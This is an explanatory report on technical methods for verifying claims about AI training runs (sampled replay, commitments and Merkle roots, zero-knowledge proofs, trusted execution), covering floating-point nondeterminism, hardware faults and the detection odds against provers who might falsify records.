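# Training replay, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution as ways to verify AI training

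## What a claim about a training run says and how it can be checked

Verification of AI training means checking a party's claims about how it trained an AI model. The party making the claims, usually a company or a state, is the prover, and the party checking them, such as a regulator, an international inspectorate or a rival government, is the verifier. A verifier with copies of the model, the training data and the code could settle most questions, but these are the prover's most valuable secrets. Researchers have proposed three main ways to address this problem: recomputing sampled parts of the training, proving the computation cryptographically, and having the chips sign reports of the software they run.

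Watching a data centre from outside does little to verify a claim about a training run, because harmful and harmless models can be trained on the same chips, and their training may differ only in code and data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed design for checking such claims, compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapons material.

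### The training step and the record of a run

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples, for a language model some passages of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and runs them through the network. This forward pass produces predictions, and a loss function condenses their errors into one number. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Last comes the optimizer, the rule that turns the gradient into new weights. In its simplest form the rule is

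wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

where wₜ stands for the weights at step t, gₜ for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, so the next update depends on more than the current weights and the current batch.

A run repeats this step, each time starting from where the last one ended. For the usual dense language model, in which every weight is used to process every token, training takes roughly 6 × P × D floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. The formula gives close to 16 trillion tokens, or about a million steps if each batch has, say, 16 million tokens.

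Repeating any stretch of such a run requires everything that went into it. Shavit calls the full record a training transcript. It holds the settings (learning rate, loss function, random seed and so on), the batches in the order they were used, and copies of the weights saved along the way. A checkpoint, which is a saved state from which training can continue, must also include the optimizer's running averages, because training restarted from the weights alone would take a different path. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) adds the position in the data, the state of every other random component, the number format, and the order in which the chips add up partial sums. That order matters because computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

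Keeping all of this for every step would take too much storage. The weights of a model with 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so saving a copy after each of a million steps would take about 810 petabytes. Developers instead save checkpoints at intervals, and the training between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment.

### Kinds of training claim

A training claim is a checkable statement about a run, and different claims need different evidence. The most basic claim is that certain weights came from certain code and data. A transcript supports this directly, because a verifier can follow the chain from the starting weights to the final ones. Shavit points out, however, that a prover could report one long run as many short ones, each supposedly initialized where the previous one stopped. He would therefore require every run to start from random weights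 produced by a known generator from a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

Another kind of claim is that a run used at most a certain amount of compute. A prover can easily show that a run used at least a certain amount by exhibiting the work, but showing a maximum also requires some assurance that the prover left nothing out. Given a complete chain from a random start, the verifier can calculate the total compute for that chain by multiplying the number of steps by the operations per step.

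A prover may also claim that some phase of training never occurred, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards the answers that score well. Shavit lists the fraction of steps spent on reinforcement learning among the properties a verifier could determine. A complete and honest transcript can show that the declared weights were produced without reinforcement learning, but not that the prover did none on any of its chips, because the prover could copy those weights and secretly keep training the copy.

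Rules can combine these elements. One of Shavit's examples would cap a model's benchmark score if its developer had used more than a set amount of compute on reinforcement learning for code generation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* covers a wider range of claims, including the location of chips and compliance with safety-testing protocols, which concern a developer's conduct as much as a computation.

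### What the EU's threshold would need

The EU's AI Act shows which claims a real rule requires. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. At half their peak speed, 16,384 H100s would pass the threshold in about two weeks. Under the Commission's text of *Article 52*, the developer itself must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will.

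If a developer reports a figure above the EU threshold, there is little left to verify on this point. If it reports a lower figure or does not notify at all, the claim to check is that cumulative compute was no more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU rule does not require a claim that a particular phase of training did not take place, though a ban on some training method would.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include compute well beyond the training steps in the "cumulative" total. If a developer has a model write 100 training samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the synthetic data is publicly accessible. Evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models do not count. A verifier who had confirmed every weight update would therefore still be missing part of the total,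 and would also need a provenance claim about the data.

Developers may give a rough estimate of training compute, based on chip-hours or on the model's size and data, as long as they believe it is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that was slightly over the threshold.

All of this rests on the developer's own figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes developers that under-report a run from those that never declare it. To detect under-reporting, it suggests comparing the chip-based estimate with the size-based one and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This would expose a large mismatch, but a developer that halved both figures would escape detection because the estimates would still agree. The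 study also suggests that the regulator make its own estimate from energy use, which is harder to manipulate if the energy data comes from someone other than the developer.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to questions about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These powers make it riskier for a company to give a false answer, but they do not give the Commission a technical way to tell whether an answer is true. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that no such method yet exists for training.

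### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

Any technical check needs records that the prover cannot change without being detected. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same one. A prover can therefore publish the hash as a commitment, which fixes the file's contents without showing them. If outsiders could guess the contents, they could check a guess by hashing it and comparing the result. To prevent this, the prover mixes a secret random number into the file before hashing and discloses the number only when it opens the commitment by revealing the file.

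A single hash is awkward for a large collection, because checking one item would mean handing over all the others. A Merkle root solves this. Take four data batches A, B, C and D, let H be the hash function, and let ‖ mean "joined to":

h(AB) = H( H(A) ‖ H(B) )

h(CD) = H( H(C) ‖ H(D) )

root = H( h(AB) ‖ h(CD) )

The prover publishes only the root. If the verifier later asks for batch C, the prover sends C, H(D) and h(AB). The verifier hashes C, then hashes the result together with H(D) to get h(CD). It then hashes h(AB) and h(CD) together and compares the result with the published root. A substituted batch would give a different root. The verifier sees C and two hashes, but not A, B or D. Each doubling of the collection adds only one hash to the answer, so for a million batches the prover sends about twenty hashes. In the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the prover publishes one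 hash before training that covers the model's architecture and the Merkle roots of the dataset and starting weights.

The prover must commit to all its checkpoints before the verifier chooses which segment to check. If the verifier announced that it would examine segment 700 before the prover handed over the checkpoints on either side, the prover could compute that one segment correctly, from any starting weights it liked, and pass regardless of what it did in the rest of the run. If the prover commits first and the verifier then draws a segment at random, the verifier might catch a false segment anywhere in the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore have the auditor sign off the finished chain of commitments before anyone opens the random seed that determines the questions.

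Shavit goes further and proposes that the prover commit to its settings and batches before training begins. At that point the prover cannot know which weights the run will produce, so it cannot work backwards from them to construct a false history. He concedes that it is not obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during the run.

A commitment stops a prover from changing its records later, but the prover could still commit to consistent records of a computation that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore add a network tap, a passive device that fingerprints the traffic between servers, to provide evidence outside the prover's control.

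### Three routes to a check

In replay, the verifier, or a machine that both sides trust, loads a committed checkpoint, recomputes the segment that follows and compares the result with the next committed checkpoint. Shavit took the idea of rerunning only selected segments from earlier research on "proof of learning", which dealt with disputes over who had trained a model. Replay is easy to understand and works on the real computation, but somebody has to open the secret records. Shavit proposes doing this on a small cluster that both parties trust and that is cut off from all networks.

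With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover shows that it carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. The verifier runs a mathematical test on data from the prover, and a false claim has a known and very small probability of passing, a property called soundness. The obstacle has been the prover's workload, and in 2023 Shavit ruled the technique out for large runs as too inefficient. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues disagree. They estimate that a proof of concept based on sampled steps could be ready in about 36 months, with single-digit-percent overhead on the training side, though nobody has built such a system.

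Trusted execution relies on an isolated part of the chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter, called a trusted execution environment. The chip uses a key held inside it to sign a report, or attestation, of the software it is running. NVIDIA already sells chips with a version of this feature. However, a prover keeps its chips in its own building and has all the time it needs to attack them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board has a similar reservation.

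### Undeclared runs

All of these methods start from a run that the prover has declared. If a developer trains a second model on chips that no one else knows about, it publishes no commitment, so the verifier has no segment to replay, no statement to test and no signed report to read. Shavit likewise says that companies could not show they had trained nothing else by volunteering hashed transcripts.

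Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets the verifier check the entries. The data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Checks on declared work therefore also give evidence about undeclared work, but only on chips in the register.

Finding the other chips is more a job for inspectors and customs officers than for cryptographers. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on detecting secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one run over many sites. Shavit proposes a directory of chip owners with random inspections. He calculated that, with 10 million chips in the world, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days with 90 percent probability would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector,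 that would require about 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency. He assumes a complete directory and chips that log snapshots of the weights in their memory, but hundreds of thousands of chips were already in circulation when he wrote, many without the necessary security features.

### Five measures for comparing the routes

For declared runs, the choice between the routes depends on five measures. One is the computing time, storage and delay a route imposes on the prover, which is easiest to judge as overhead, a percentage of the cost of training. Shavit expects developers to accept 1 percent far more readily than 20 percent, which on a $100 million run would be $1 million and $20 million. Another is the work required of the verifier, which must be measured separately because a route can shift work from one side to the other. A zero-knowledge proof takes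 a lot of work to produce and little to check, whereas replay may require the verifier to help run a cluster of its own.

To trust a verification method, the verifier needs reason to believe the result, and the prover needs reason to believe that its secrets will stay secret. The same component may reassure one and alarm the other. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object to special verification chips partly because a handful of vendors own the designs, which is a liability in an agreement between states that do not trust each other's suppliers.

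The remaining two measures, tolerance of floating-point differences and scale, are technical. Two honest runs of the same computation can differ in their last digits. A method may require results that are identical in every bit or accept a margin, but a margin wide enough for honest differences may also allow cheating. Scale is whether a method can handle hundreds of billions of weights on tens of thousands of chips, and kinds of training other than the dense pre-training for which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their scheme. The largest zero-knowledge systems in their survey handle models of 13 billion weights, about a thirtieth of Llama 3.1's 405 billion, and the only one that covers training at that size proves a single fine-tuning step at a time.

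## Why repeating a training run gives slightly different numbers

Two honest runs of the same training code, with the same data and the same random seed, often end with different weights. The cause is rounding, which makes a long sum depend on the order in which the machine adds its terms.

In floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions, (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c) as it would in ordinary arithmetic, because the computer rounds each result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

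The number formats used in training keep more digits but behave the same way. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders. In a 32-bit format, the two sums differ by about two millionths. Rounding them to 16 bits makes the difference about 8,000 times as large, because the sums happen to lie at a point where the 16-bit format switches from rounding down to rounding up. One sum becomes 23.390625 and the other 23.375.

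### Where the order changes

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for training, split a long sum among many groups of threads that run in parallel. In the fastest method, each group adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order in which groups finish depends on small delays in memory access, so even the same chip can produce different totals from one run to the next.

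Most of a training step can avoid this variation with little loss of speed. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of reproducible training from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, reports that matrix multiplication varies only if the software splits a single sum across several thread groups, which large training batches rarely require. The main exception is the backward pass of attention, which lets each token draw on information from other tokens. The gradient for each token's "query" is a sum of contributions from all the tokens it attended to, and the usual software spreads those contributions across the whole chip. When Qiang and colleagues repeated an identical backward pass ten times, the largest deviation in the gradient averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when each token could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models.

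Communication between chips also causes variation. Chips that work on different parts of a batch must add up their gradients, and NVIDIA's communication library can pass the partial sums around a ring or up a tree, which changes the order of addition. Software libraries also contain several algorithms for the same multiplication, and an update may change which one runs. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that even arranging the same numbers differently in memory can change the order of addition. Its researchers work mainly at Gensyn, a company that builds a market for outsourced AI training.

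The effects of changing the chip model are harder to control. Chip models have different numbers of compute units and cache sizes, so the software divides the work differently on each. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that NVIDIA's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 differ in how they round, how they treat extremely small numbers, and the order in which they sum numbers.

### How a small difference grows

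A rounding difference in the weights after one step feeds into every later gradient. Let dₜ be the difference in one weight between two runs at step t. Applying the basic update rule to both runs gives approximately

dₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − ηc) dₜ + eₜ

where η is the learning rate, c is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight changes, and eₜ is the new rounding difference from that step. If c is positive and not too large, the old difference shrinks. If c is negative, it grows. Growth of only 0.1 percent per step would multiply a difference by about 22,000 over 10,000 steps. In a network with billions of interacting weights, differences need to grow along only some combinations of weights for the two runs to drift apart.

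Srivastava and colleagues measured this drift on three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Every run used the same software version and random seed, with the software's deterministic settings switched on. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but the weights from different types grew further apart as training went on. The trained image classifiers had accuracies of 89.9, 90.2 and 90.7 percent.

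A verifier who replays only one segment has an easier task, because the replay starts from the prover's checkpoint and differences can build up only over that segment. But the verifier still can't check the result by comparing hashes, because changing a single bit among billions of weights gives a completely different hash.

### Accepting results within a tolerance

The simplest remedy is to accept a segment if the recomputed weights w′ are close enough to the committed weights w:

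‖w′ − w‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance. The verifier must set ε above the largest difference that hardware alone produces, or it will reject honest provers.

This comparison requires the weights themselves, which for Llama 3.1 means loading about 810 gigabytes per checkpoint, whereas a bit-exact comparison needs only a 32-byte hash. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that the original proof-of-learning protocol, which compares saved weights in this way, would have to store 2.78 gigabytes for a single training step of GPT-2.

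A dishonest prover can also exploit the margin by shifting the weights by slightly less than ε in each segment, always in the same direction. After 1,000 segments, the total shift may approach 1,000ε even though every segment passes. The prover can hide data in the margin as well. If the tolerance left only the last bit of each weight free, a model with 405 billion weights could hold about 50 gigabytes of hidden data.

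Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers describing attacks that forged proofs of learning by exploiting the allowance for honest error. Arun and colleagues conclude that verification methods of this kind may suit only low-value tasks.

Rounding differences matter more for some claims than for others. A prover could hardly hide a doubling of its compute in them, but replacing a few examples in a batch of millions of tokens changes the gradient only slightly. A match within the tolerance ε is therefore much weaker evidence that the prover used exactly the declared data than that it used roughly the declared compute. Shorter segments allow a smaller ε, which leaves less room for cheating, but they require more checkpoints.

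### Fixing the order on one type of chip

If every sum runs in a fixed order, two runs on the same type of chip give the same bits. In their June 2026 paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much this slows training when engineers choose the settings for each operation separately instead of using the PyTorch framework's single switch. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, a step took 540.3 milliseconds instead of 531.8, or 1.6 percent longer. The overhead rose to 3.9 percent at 4,096 tokens and 8.2 percent at 8,192.

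Almost all of this slowdown comes from attention. Fixing the algorithm for matrix multiplication caused a slowdown of about 0.8 percent, and fixing the order of communication caused almost none in this setup. The backward pass of attention on its own slowed by 23 to 82 percent, with larger slowdowns for longer sequences, because the thread groups had to wait for one another before adding their results.

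Qiang and colleagues tried to shorten that wait. They found that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, reduced the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9 percent, so the pass took up to about 61 percent longer. Much of the loss came from poor scheduling. If three processors each hold part of the data, and all must contribute to the gradients of queries 1, 2 and 3, starting with query 1 makes them finish it together and have to take turns adding their results. In the new schedule, one processor handles the queries in the order 1, 2, 3, another in the order 2, 3, 1 and the third in the order 3, 1, 2. No two processors then add to the same gradient at once, and the order of addition for each query stays fixed.

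Language models need a more complicated version, because later tokens can look back at more text than earlier ones and the processors therefore have unequal amounts of work. For this case, Qiang and colleagues pair long tasks with short ones. With m attention heads (parallel copies of the operation), n processors, a computing time c per block of data and a time r to add its result, their simplified model gives these total times:

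existing schedule: about m n (c + r) + (n − 1) r

new schedule: m (n + 1)(c + r) / 2

For large n, the new schedule should take about half as long. On NVIDIA H800s, the best measured speedup was only 1.28 times, partly because the new schedule needs more of the chip's fastest memory and more signals between processors. For some model shapes, a simpler schedule that processes the queries in reverse order was faster.

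These gains are relative to the old deterministic mode. Even if the largest speedup applied where the slowdown was worst, throughput would still be about a fifth lower than with the nondeterministic version. The saving was 2 to 10 percent over the forward and backward passes of a complete language model layer. Qiang and colleagues report that the average, about 5 percent, matches their experience of training on thousands of GPUs.

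Tensor parallelism poses a harder problem. It splits individual matrix multiplications among the chips in one server, which then have to add up partial results in every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the order of these sums varied for messages above 128 megabytes. One setting that kept the order constant reduced communication bandwidth by 64 percent, and the other reduced it by 89 percent, which the researchers call unusable. Communication between servers was already deterministic in their two-server test.

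They are unsure how much the lost bandwidth would slow a real run. In one place they estimate that the 64 percent loss could make each step 6 to 10 percent longer. Elsewhere they expect a small effect because the chips can compute while they communicate, but they have not tested this. They propose a custom program for the eight chips in a server, where the fixed wiring and message sizes should allow a fixed order with little overhead.

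The range of 1.6 to 8.2 percent therefore leaves out tensor parallelism, which large runs commonly use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues extrapolate from eight chips to thousands when they apply these percentages to a $100 million run of a 405-billion-weight model and get an added cost of $1.6 million to $8.2 million. Sequences longer than 8,192 tokens would probably also raise the percentage, judging by the trend in their measurements.

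### Making different chips agree

A verifier may not have the prover's type of chip, or may not trust it. Srivastava and colleagues let the two sides use different GPUs by having both calculate in a more precise format than the model needs. In their experiments, both sides computed in 64 bits and rounded to 32 bits after every layer. Differences between chips first appear in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them.

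It fails when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as in the three-number sum above. To prevent this, the prover logs whether it rounded up or down, and the verifier copies that choice. But copying can also cause errors. Suppose the prover's value is just below a 32-bit number U and rounds up to it, while the verifier's value is just above U. If the verifier also rounds up, it gets the next 32-bit number above U. The prover therefore logs a direction only if its value is further than a set threshold from the number it rounds to, and otherwise writes "ignore".

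The method gave identical weights for every pairing of the three GPUs, for both ResNet-50 and GPT-2. With Srivastava and colleagues' unoptimised prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The compressed logs took up 96 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2.

Those logs would be a serious burden at large scale. The GPT-2 test used only 512 tokens per step and logged about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a step with 16 million tokens would produce more than 600 gigabytes, and a model with more and wider layers would produce more per token. Nearly all of this data would be unnecessary, since the verifier in the test had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Srivastava and colleagues suggest predicting which values will need correction, but they do not yet have a reliable way to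 do so.

The log also gives the prover some influence over the result. If the prover knows which GPU the verifier will use, it can find n borderline roundings, work out the 2ⁿ models that different rounding choices would produce, and pick the one it prefers. All of these models come from the declared data and settings, so the prover cannot insert a backdoor of its choice. According to the paper, changing the order of the training data altered the model far more than differences between GPUs did. The paper does not settle what a determined prover could achieve within these limits.

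Arun and colleagues avoid the log by making every chip add in the same order. Their library, RepOps (short for reproducible operators), replaces the standard programs for common operations. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a sum of products. RepOps can compute different entries at the same time, but it always adds the products for each entry in the same order. This leaves some processors idle, especially when the matrices are small. The table gives the extra time compared with PyTorch's standard programs.

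| Model and task | GPU | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

The low figure for the 1-billion-weight Llama on an A100 suggests that larger models on better hardware lose less, but the 8-billion-weight model does not continue that trend. Its task was also different. It did not fit in memory for full training, so Arun and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added weights.

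They argue that their approach is safer than a rounding log because nothing guarantees that differences between chips will stay in the extra digits. They also cite its suitability for lower precision as an advantage, but the tested version works only in 32 bits because chips follow the common standard for 16-bit arithmetic less consistently. Neither method has yet been extended to training across several GPUs, while a frontier run uses thousands of GPUs and mostly 16-bit arithmetic.

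### Keeping the whole software stack exact

Even if all these measurements are right, bit-exact training may still be impractical. The framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler, the custom programs and the system that loads the data must all be exact at once, and variation in any one of them is enough to spoil the result. Some operations lack a deterministic version, and chip makers keep parts of their code closed. Arun and colleagues, for example, could not inspect NVIDIA's cuDNN library to see how it achieves its speed. Any update may change the order of a sum without notice, so a developer would have to freeze its software or test it again after every change. This extra work would fall on honest developers too, and would give them a reason to move computation to chips outside the scheme.

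Developers have their own reasons to want determinism. When a run suddenly goes wrong, engineers can find the cause more easily if they can reproduce the failure exactly. Qiang and colleagues say that industry increasingly treats deterministic training as standard practice.

The software can change over time, as long as the verifier has the version that produced each segment it replays. A prover could archive each version, commit to its hash and change versions only at a checkpoint, so that each segment between checkpoints would use a single version. A verifier could run closed libraries without seeing their source code. If it used different hardware, it would need to know the order in which the original run added numbers, which a vendor might disclose without revealing much else about its design.

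These replies are most convincing for a large pre-training run that uses one type of chip and the same operations for weeks. They are weaker for experimental work, where engineers write new programs all the time, and they do not remove the cost of testing.

### Hardware faults that resemble cheating

Even with perfect software, a repeated run can give different results because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. Engineers call this silent data corruption. A fault may flip one bit in a stored number or give the wrong answer to a multiplication, and training continues from the incorrect value.

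Using two studies from 2021, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about one fault per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run the size of Llama 3.1, which they take as roughly 10 million GPU-hours, would then have between 100 and 1,000 faults. If every fault changed the weights and the run had 1,000 segments, about 10 percent of the segments would fail an exact replay at the lower rate and about 63 percent at the higher. The real share would be smaller if some faults don't affect the weights. An error in one segment would not make later segments fail, because each replay starts from the committed checkpoint, which already contains the error.

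A verifier that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon accuse an honest prover. If it dismissed isolated mismatches as hardware faults, a dishonest prover could tamper with a few segments and blame the hardware. Repeating the replay does not distinguish a fault from tampering, because a correct recomputation disagrees with the committed result in both cases.

Tracing a mismatch to its source may help distinguish a hardware fault from cheating. Arun and colleagues' procedure narrows a disagreement to one training step and then to one operation within it. A single wrong number in an otherwise correct matrix would suggest a fault, whereas a replaced batch of data would already show up in the inputs. But a careful cheat could imitate the pattern of real faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list reliable statistical tests for distinguishing faults from cheating as an open problem,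 and say that researchers must first measure how current chips fail. Until such tests exist, the two sides would have to agree in advance how many unexplained mismatches to allow and what kind of investigation would follow.

### What replay, proofs and attestation require

Replay works only if the results of two training runs agree. The verifier must either reproduce the prover's order of operations exactly, which may slow the run, or accept differences within a tolerance, which leaves room for cheating. Hardware faults can also make the results differ.

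A zero-knowledge proof requires an exact definition of the arithmetic, although no second party has to obtain the same numbers. Many existing systems use fixed-point numbers, which give the same sum in any order, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPU's own calculation, so their specification has to state the number format, the rounding rule and the order of every sum. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result, and the checker can accept only the result from the declared order. Their prover also reruns each challenged step to recover its intermediate values, so it must still be able to repeat the step bit for bit on its own hardware.

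Attestation does not require repeated runs to give the same result or the arithmetic to be defined. The verifier checks the chip's signed report instead of comparing weights, so the prover can use the fastest programs available, including nondeterministic ones. For the same reason, attestation does not detect silent hardware faults. The report can correctly describe the software even when the chip has added two numbers wrongly.

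## Replay: recomputing randomly chosen stretches of the run

A verifier that can reproduce training closely enough to compare results can check a run by recomputing a random sample of its segments, much as a financial auditor checks a sample of invoices. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the training itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that routinely repeated whole runs would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined.

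### The procedure

1. Before training, the prover commits to its code, settings and data, and to the order in which the run will use the data.
2. During training, the prover saves a full checkpoint at the end of every segment.
3. After the last step, the prover publishes a Merkle root that covers all the checkpoints.
4. The verifier draws k segments at random.
5. For each of these segments, the prover opens its commitments to the starting checkpoint, the batches of data and the end checkpoint. The verifier confirms that they fit the published hashes.
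6. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared batches and compares the resulting weights with the committed end checkpoint.

Because each replay starts from one of the prover's own checkpoints, the verifier can replay segments in any order or side by side.

The verifier could pick the random numbers itself, but the prover might suspect it of choosing segments for the secrets they contain, and other states might suspect it of leaking its choice in advance. A public source of randomness removes both suspicions. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, proposes a randomness beacon, which publishes a fresh random number at regular intervals. The draw depends on the first number published after the prover has sealed its records. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the hash of the next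 block in a blockchain. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for outsourced training, also draws the segments only after the prover has posted its Merkle root.

### How many segments to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false, meaning that a replay would reject them. A segment drawn at random is then honest with probability 1 − f. If the verifier draws k segments independently, all of them are honest with probability (1 − f)^k, so the probability of finding at least one false segment is

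P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Solving for k gives the number of draws for any desired probability:

k = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

For f = 1 percent and P = 99 percent, k is ln(0.01) / ln(0.99), or about 458.2, so the verifier has to check 459 segments. In a run with 10,000 segments of equal length, this takes 4.6 percent of the compute used for training.

In practice a verifier would not draw the same segment twice, which makes its chances slightly better. Xia and colleagues give the exact formula for this case. With m false segments among N,

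P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, this lowers the number of checks to about 450. The simpler formula is accurate enough for most purposes, and in experiments on small networks Nguyen and colleagues found that it roughly matched the detection rate they measured.

The simpler formula does not depend on the total number of segments. If the prover divided the same run into a million segments and 1 percent of them were false, 459 checks would still suffice, and they would take less than 0.05 percent of the training compute. Shorter segments therefore reduce the compute the verifier needs, but the prover has to store more checkpoints.

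### Violations in very few segments

Sampling works well when a violation affects much of the run. If the prover secretly ran twice the declared number of steps between every pair of checkpoints, every segment would be false and a single replay would reveal it. The chance of detection is much lower when only a few segments are false, as the exact formula shows for a run with 10,000 segments.

| False segments | Chance that 459 checks find one | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
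|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | about 450 |
| 10 | 37.5% | about 3,700 |
| 1 | 4.6% | 9,900 |

To be nearly certain of finding a single false segment, the verifier would have to repeat nearly the whole run.

A prover could hide a large amount of training behind a single false segment. It could present the checkpoints of one training run up to some point and then continue with those of another run, whose earlier history it never declares. Most of the final model's abilities may come from that undeclared training, yet only the segment across the join is false. Later segments still pass, because a replay does not test where its starting checkpoint came from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that random sampling is unlikely to find such joins, and recommends low-compute tests that the verifier can apply to every segment.

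A low probability of detection may still deter some provers. Shavit assumes a prover that will break the rules only if it can keep appearing to comply. Whether a 4.6 percent risk of exposure would deter such a prover depends on the penalty and on how many times the prover would have to take that risk.

### Choosing segments by the size of the weight change

Separate training runs usually produce very different weights, so a record that splices two together tends to contain an unusually large change between checkpoints. A verifier with access to all the checkpoints can measure these changes without doing any training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* that verifiers replay the stretches with the largest changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data). They argued that honest updates tend to be small and that errors in a forged record would be easiest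 to detect in the large updates.

If the verifier checked only the segments with the largest weight changes, however, the prover would know where to avoid cheating. Mixing targeted and random checks is safer. In the run with 10,000 segments, the verifier could replay the 100 segments with the largest changes and another 359 drawn at random from the rest. It would then be certain to catch a single false segment among those 100. The chance of catching one with an ordinary weight change would fall only slightly, from 4.6 percent with 459 random checks to 3.6 percent.

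How much this helps depends on the violation. Xia and colleagues ranked the steps of 200-step fine-tuning runs by how unusual their loss changes and update sizes were. In runs of a model with 7 billion weights, the high-ranked group contained 9 of the 15 steps where they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped the update.

They then calculated how many checks would give at least a 90 percent chance of selecting a false step, and timed audits of that size on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Compared with purely random selection, targeting reduced the median audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two settings with altered learning rates. When the high-ranked group contained none of the skipped updates, the audit took 38 percent longer. The savings are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the number of checks knowing which steps were false, and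 a real verifier would not know this. A prover could also report smoother figures to keep a false step out of the high-ranked group. The verifier could avoid that problem by measuring the weight changes directly from the committed checkpoints, but only at the intervals at which the prover saved them.

### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

Researchers originally developed replay for purposes other than treaties or regulation. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a tree of hashes over saved checkpoints and the recomputation of the steps between them. A year later, Jia and colleagues developed a full protocol, proof-of-learning, to settle who owns a model after a theft and to check the work of outside computers that take part in a training run.

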